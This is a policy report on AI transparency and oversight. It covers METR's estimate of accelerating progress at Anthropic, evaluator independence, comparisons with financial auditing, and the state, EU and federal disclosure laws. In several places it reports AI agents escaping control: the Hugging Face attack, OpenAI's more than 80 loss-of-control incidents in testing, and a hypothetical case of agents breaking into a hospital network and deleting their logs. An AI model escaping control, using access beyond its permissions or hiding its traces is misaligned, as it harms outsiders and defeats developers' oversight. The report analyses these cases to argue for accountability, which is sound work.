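*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

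In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's successive models rose before and after October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For unreleased models, an important date was when most employees could first use them. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

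Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models Anthropic had not released. Someone who saw only the released models could have missed much of this difference.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores implied, which would make the later improvement look too large. Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on open-ended work may be slower.

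Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, that guess implies it would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI.

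The interviews helped METR avoid reading too much into informal polls, in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. An engineer who can write an experiment in minutes may still wait days for it to run. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and others said AI let them try ideas they would once have skipped.

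METR found no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than ideal.

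McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, which he called "a tradeoff". In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

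The argument is better than most appeals to trade secrets, because helping rivals accelerate would make the danger worse. It also suits Anthropic, which most wants to keep secret the facts that would most help a rival. A reader can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided any particular redaction. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the full evidence to a second group, under the same confidentiality terms, and letting it publish whether it agreed with METR. The second group might well disagree, since the METR team was not unanimous and METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

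METR's other publication that day shows what an evaluator can add even when readers can't see the evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

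No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. But progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research at a doubling, so "not yet" reassured readers far more than "about two" would have. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

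In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

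On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have hastened this decision, though McCandlish had already promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

### How independent are the evaluators?

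METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does take free access and tokens (credits for running models), which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty, another of its evaluators, is harder to judge by that standard because its owner, the consulting firm Accenture, sells services based on Anthropic's models and so has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

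Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the White House Accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Even without bribery, a developer can influence the findings by picking the evaluator most likely to agree with it. Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing METR, which had already criticised it.

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with the least access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more open.

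METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work and did not object to its five redactions. It thought that disclosing the redacted material would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It corrected the stated reasons for two redactions, including one labeled as intellectual property that was only commercially sensitive.

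In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could not veto the final publication, but each could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information. The report would then cover only the companies that stayed. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could fully automate it. METR later updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic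 to make.

After METR criticized it, Anthropic let METR see far more by August and gave METR's staff desks by October. This is good evidence that criticism need not end access at Anthropic under its present leaders. It is weaker evidence of how other developers would react, or of what would happen after a finding that would stop a valuable release. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had admitted to worrying about future invitations.

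### What financial auditors learned from Enron

Investors faced a similar problem long before AI. A company knows its own finances much better than its shareholders do, so an outside auditor checks the accounts. The company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to check less carefully.

The energy company Enron used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen would have lost both fees if it had lost the client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed.

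Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which also protects whistleblowers at listed companies. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and made them change the partner in charge every five years. Independent directors, not executives, must now hire and pay the auditor. Congress also created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. When a listed company's auditor leaves or is dismissed, securities rules require the company to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements about the accounts.

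METR is more independent of Anthropic than Andersen was of Enron, because it doesn't take Anthropic's money. Financial auditors are better placed in most other ways. A listed company must have an audit, and it can't redact the auditor's opinion or dismiss the auditor without announcing it. Requiring AI developers to announce when an evaluator leaves, and whether the two disagreed, would burden them little and reveal no trade secrets.

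Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about "auditing" AI safety. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She wants evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can develop such standards. Anthropic's redactions are therefore more harmful than they first appear, because they also prevent other researchers from learning how to judge the next case.

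Sarbanes–Oxley left companies paying their auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative in an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

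A levy on developers could finance a similar fund for frontier AI, and a public body could assign the evaluators. Repeating measurements would be harder, since AI evaluators measure nothing as definite as the weight of particles in a chimney. Very few groups have METR's expertise, so assigning evaluators at random would also make little difference until there were more.

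## What must the companies disclose by law?

Anthropic chose to show METR its evidence and to redact most of it for the public. The law takes some of these choices away from developers. California and the European Union already require them to publish safety documents and report certain incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Lawsuits and the rules for selling shares also bring out information, mostly as a by-product.

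### California, New York and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first American state law of this kind. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then rewrote that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to copy most of SB 53. The EU regulates the same companies through the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to comply with that chapter.

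| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
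| **Must be published** | A safety framework, reasons for changing it, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to reduce risk |
| **Goes only to authorities** | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a registration statement naming certain owners | Full frameworks and model reports, technical documentation on request, serious incident reports |
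| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

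The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can work it out before training starts. But better algorithms can produce a very capable model with less computing power, so such a model could fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although only the legislature can change it.

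Both states target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

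The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance in some other way.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. It could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which the same company takes in about every 26 minutes. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw the model from the market. SB 53 gives no comparable powers to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports.

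### A plan without a standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, and the company decides what to promise on each. The subjects include how the company sets its capability thresholds, how it protects model weights, and how it manages models that might get around oversight during internal use.

The law holds developers to their own promises, so it restricts those that make firm promises the most and gives every company a reason to make vaguer ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if its safeguards fail more than once in 1,000 attacks, and another promises only to consider the test results before release. The first would break the law by releasing a model whose safeguards failed twice in 1,000 attacks, while the second could legally release one whose safeguards failed 200 times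 in 1,000, provided it had considered the results. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were stricter. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to design a replacement, and one draft included annual audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits. New York's original act banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state dropped the ban and an annual audit before the act took effect, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets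 a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The state also cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

Lawmakers often make companies write their own safety plans when the companies understand the hazards better than officials do. American seafood processors, for example, must write plans for controlling the hazards in their plants, but federal inspectors can also inspect those plants, and regulators set limits for some contaminants. California requires AI companies to write similar plans, but without comparable inspections or limits.

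The EU comes closer to setting a standard. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission could decide that a company had followed its plan and still done too little. But under the Code, each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. How strict the standard is therefore depends largely on how often the AI Office is willing to disagree with those definitions.

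Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This could be their most useful provision, because it applies to whatever a company chooses to publish. But cases under it could be hard to win. METR criticised Anthropic's August report for understating how much AI had sped up its research, but the wording was consistent with the company's own private estimate, which would give it a strong defence. Companies that redact a document must keep the full version for five years, so the evidence for a case should still exist.

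### One incident under three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large Californian developer discovers that AI agents running on an unreleased model have escaped from a hacking test. They broke into the network of a French hospital, copied some records and deleted part of their own logs. They hurt nobody, and the repairs will cost $5 million.

California requires a report only if this was a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or death caused by loss of control. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deleting logs probably counts as deception, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. But the developer could argue that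 it need not report anything, because a $5 million break-in is little evidence about the risk of a disaster 200 times as expensive. If it is wrong, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, giving only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved.

New York uses the same definition, so whether the company had to report would depend on the same argument. If it did, it would have to send the report to the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) by 4 March. But New York's law might not apply if the company had built and tested the model entirely in California.

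New York also words its deadline better. Its 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. At OpenAI, some staff saw warning signs in May 2026 that its leaders did not understand until July. A company in that position could more easily claim in California that it had not yet discovered the incident.

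Under the EU's Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, so the deadline here would be 6 March. But the EU's rules mainly concern models that a company has put on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover unreleased ones. The case for reporting would be stronger if some of the agents had run on a released model, as in the Hugging Face attack.

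None of these laws would make the developer tell the hospital or the public. European data protection law would require the hospital to report the stolen records, but the 72-hour deadline would start only when it noticed the theft. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028.

If the agents had disabled equipment and a patient had died, both states would clearly require the developer to report the incident. The 24-hour rule is of limited help because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. While agents are still inside the hospital's network and have not yet injured anyone, the developer has to report the danger only if the deception category applies. A warning system should cover this case above all, and lawmakers could ensure that it does by requiring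 a report whenever a model escapes control and endangers life.

### Enforcement so far

The real case went much like the invented one. Jonathan Snow, a senior official in California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had been more cautious in July, writing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was unclear whether the law applied. They pointed out that a report is supposed to help officials judge whether a model is deceptive or dangerous, but these laws make the company judge that before it has to report.

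They suggest requiring companies to report any event that would change the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected dangerous abilities and security failures. This would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would also produce many more reports, so they would let companies send brief notices at first and combine less urgent cases into periodic reports.

As early as February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required, and argued that SB 53 had made those commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). Greg Casar later raised the same release in his letter. If the attorney general took up the case, a court would have to interpret OpenAI's wording, which would at least show companies how precisely they must keep their promises.

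By early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Companies may be complying, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The European Commission has also had the power to impose fines for only four months.

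New York has prepared more visibly. On 17 November its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT has opened a portal where large developers must register, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks. A similar law in Illinois takes effect on the same day as New York's and requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, but the company will still largely decide what its framework contains. DIGIT may eventually have more influence over that content, because it can add reporting rules without new legislation.

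### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In its disclosure filings in autumn 2026, Anthropic warned about profit and rivals and announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. In doing so, it answered questions about motives and pace that legislators had been asking for months.

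Getting such answers wrong is unusually risky under American securities law. If the document that registers a share offering contains an important falsehood or omission, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The law protects honest forecasts by listed companies, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

Companies also get into trouble for describing a known problem as a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that it had warned investors its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape control without mentioning that they already had.

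But the law protects investors, so a danger to the public has to appear in a filing only if it could also hurt the company enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Google's parent and Meta have such large businesses outside frontier AI that they could reasonably treat an incident as unimportant when Anthropic could not. OpenAI isn't listed and files no public annual reports, though it can't legally lie to the investors who buy its shares privately. In their risk sections, companies also tend to list everything that could go wrong without saying how likely it is.

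Listed companies must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important. That rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, so it might not cover an Anthropic agent that broke into someone else's network.

### What lawsuits bring out

In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath before trial. A judge settles disputes over what a company must produce, so the plaintiff doesn't need the support of a majority on a congressional committee. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to directors before they fired Sam Altman, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". OpenAI had never published the memo, and no congressional committee had obtained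 it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after subpoenaing it in the autumn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community). The case therefore relies on laws much older and broader than SB 53.

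IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the most important new fact in the complaint: OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they may not all have been attacks on outsiders. Casar had asked for similar figures in August and received none, but state investigators with a subpoena got a count within weeks. The public learned of it when the state sued. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

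OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The reply has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, and a company that counts its failures carefully gives prosecutors more to cite. But several companies can make the same mistake, so the reply doesn't show that OpenAI's testing was adequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

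The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The more serious demands are that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and that a judge order changes to its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could require OpenAI to meet a set level of safety, which SB 53 doesn't require of any company.

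Other lawsuits could add to the record. Florida alleges in one that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has also sued OpenAI. If its case gets far enough, its lawyers could request internal safety reviews and question the people who wrote them. An advocacy group may first have to convince a judge that OpenAI's conduct harmed it, whereas a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf.

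Litigation is an unreliable way to inform the public. Judges often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and a settlement can end the case before anyone else reads them. But some plaintiffs insist on publication. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required the companies to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. A state that settles with an AI company could similarly require the company to publish its safety records, with dangerous technical details removed.

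Lawsuits may also lead companies to look less hard for incidents. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar rule for AI developers could protect prompt and complete reports while leaving companies liable for any damage and for anything they concealed.

### The dispute over a federal law

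The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override ("pre-empt") them.

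Several federal proposals would impose new duties on AI developers in exchange for overriding some state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would make developers liable for a wide range of harms and override certain state laws, though states could still provide stronger protections (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). In June, a House draft called the Great American AI Act proposed twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

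The most promising talks took place in the Senate in September, among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Under this duty, the commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send government auditors to test a company's products. The negotiators also considered letting the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

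A duty of care would address the main weakness of SB 53, because officials or a court could find that a company had acted unreasonably even if it followed its own plan. But the sources who described the talks to Reuters did not explain what "reasonable" would mean. If it meant following the industry's usual practice, the companies would again be setting their own standard.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared at the time that the bill would let the industry police itself. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national rules that month, so a company can sincerely support "mandatory" rules that its critics regard as self-regulation. Asking who writes the safety standard is more informative than asking whether a company supports mandatory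 rules.

On 16 September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate calling for the government to set binding standards and for independent auditors to check every advanced model (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The letter does not specify how strict the standards should be, and a coalition that broad might disagree about this.

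Pre-emption would be a fair exchange only if the federal rules were stronger than the state laws they replaced. Companies reasonably complain about filing slightly different reports in California, New York and Illinois. But California and New York already let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. Congress could therefore remove most of that duplication without stopping states from regulating anything else.

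Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed a more demanding plan. It called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike SB 53, this plan would restrict what a company does internally before any release. Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

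Trump thinks existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He also dismissed the calls for limits as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The California lawsuit partly supports his view, since Bonta could use laws that predate modern AI. But those laws mostly work after something has gone wrong, and they don't oblige a company to report a near miss. President Biden used a law on defence production to make developers report the results of safety tests on their largest models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Existing powers could therefore do more than they do now, but only if a president chose to use them.

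Democrats have offered their own plans since the September talks. On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In late November, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the following year (Mills, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, 2026). The Democrats' control of Congress from January makes a bill more likely to pass, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

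### Cost, entrenchment, China and box-ticking

Cost is a reason to be careful about which safeguards the law requires, but a weak reason not to make companies tell the authorities about an escape. In August, while asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, OpenAI said that its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during development for serious incidents such as break-ins. Such monitoring uses computing power and engineers' time, whereas a company that already has a framework and investigates its own incidents can report them quite cheaply.

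**Entrenchment of large firms.** Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought such protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by limiting its framework and risk summary requirements, and its fines, to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents.

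Sacks's accusation is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to adopt expensive practices that it already follows. But regulatory capture can also produce weak laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, and the final laws in both states dropped audit requirements that would have applied mainly to the largest companies. The best test is whether a proposal would constrain the companies that support it. Amodei's waiting period would constrain Anthropic, which relies on its own models for much of its research, and would probably constrain a start-up with a much weaker model less.

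The objection about competition with China deserves weight in the debate over Amodei's plan, but not in the debate over disclosure, because sending California a confidential report doesn't delay the next model. Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said in September that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's position in the race. The state laws can also apply to foreign companies. New York's act covers any large developer whose frontier model operates there, which could include a Chinese one, though the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

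A company could publish every required document and learn nothing about its models. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones, unless the law sets minimum requirements. Lawmakers could set those requirements and let officials choose some of the tests without warning. They could also require companies to report the number of incidents in a standard form. Bonta's complaint suggests that OpenAI, at least, could already supply that number.
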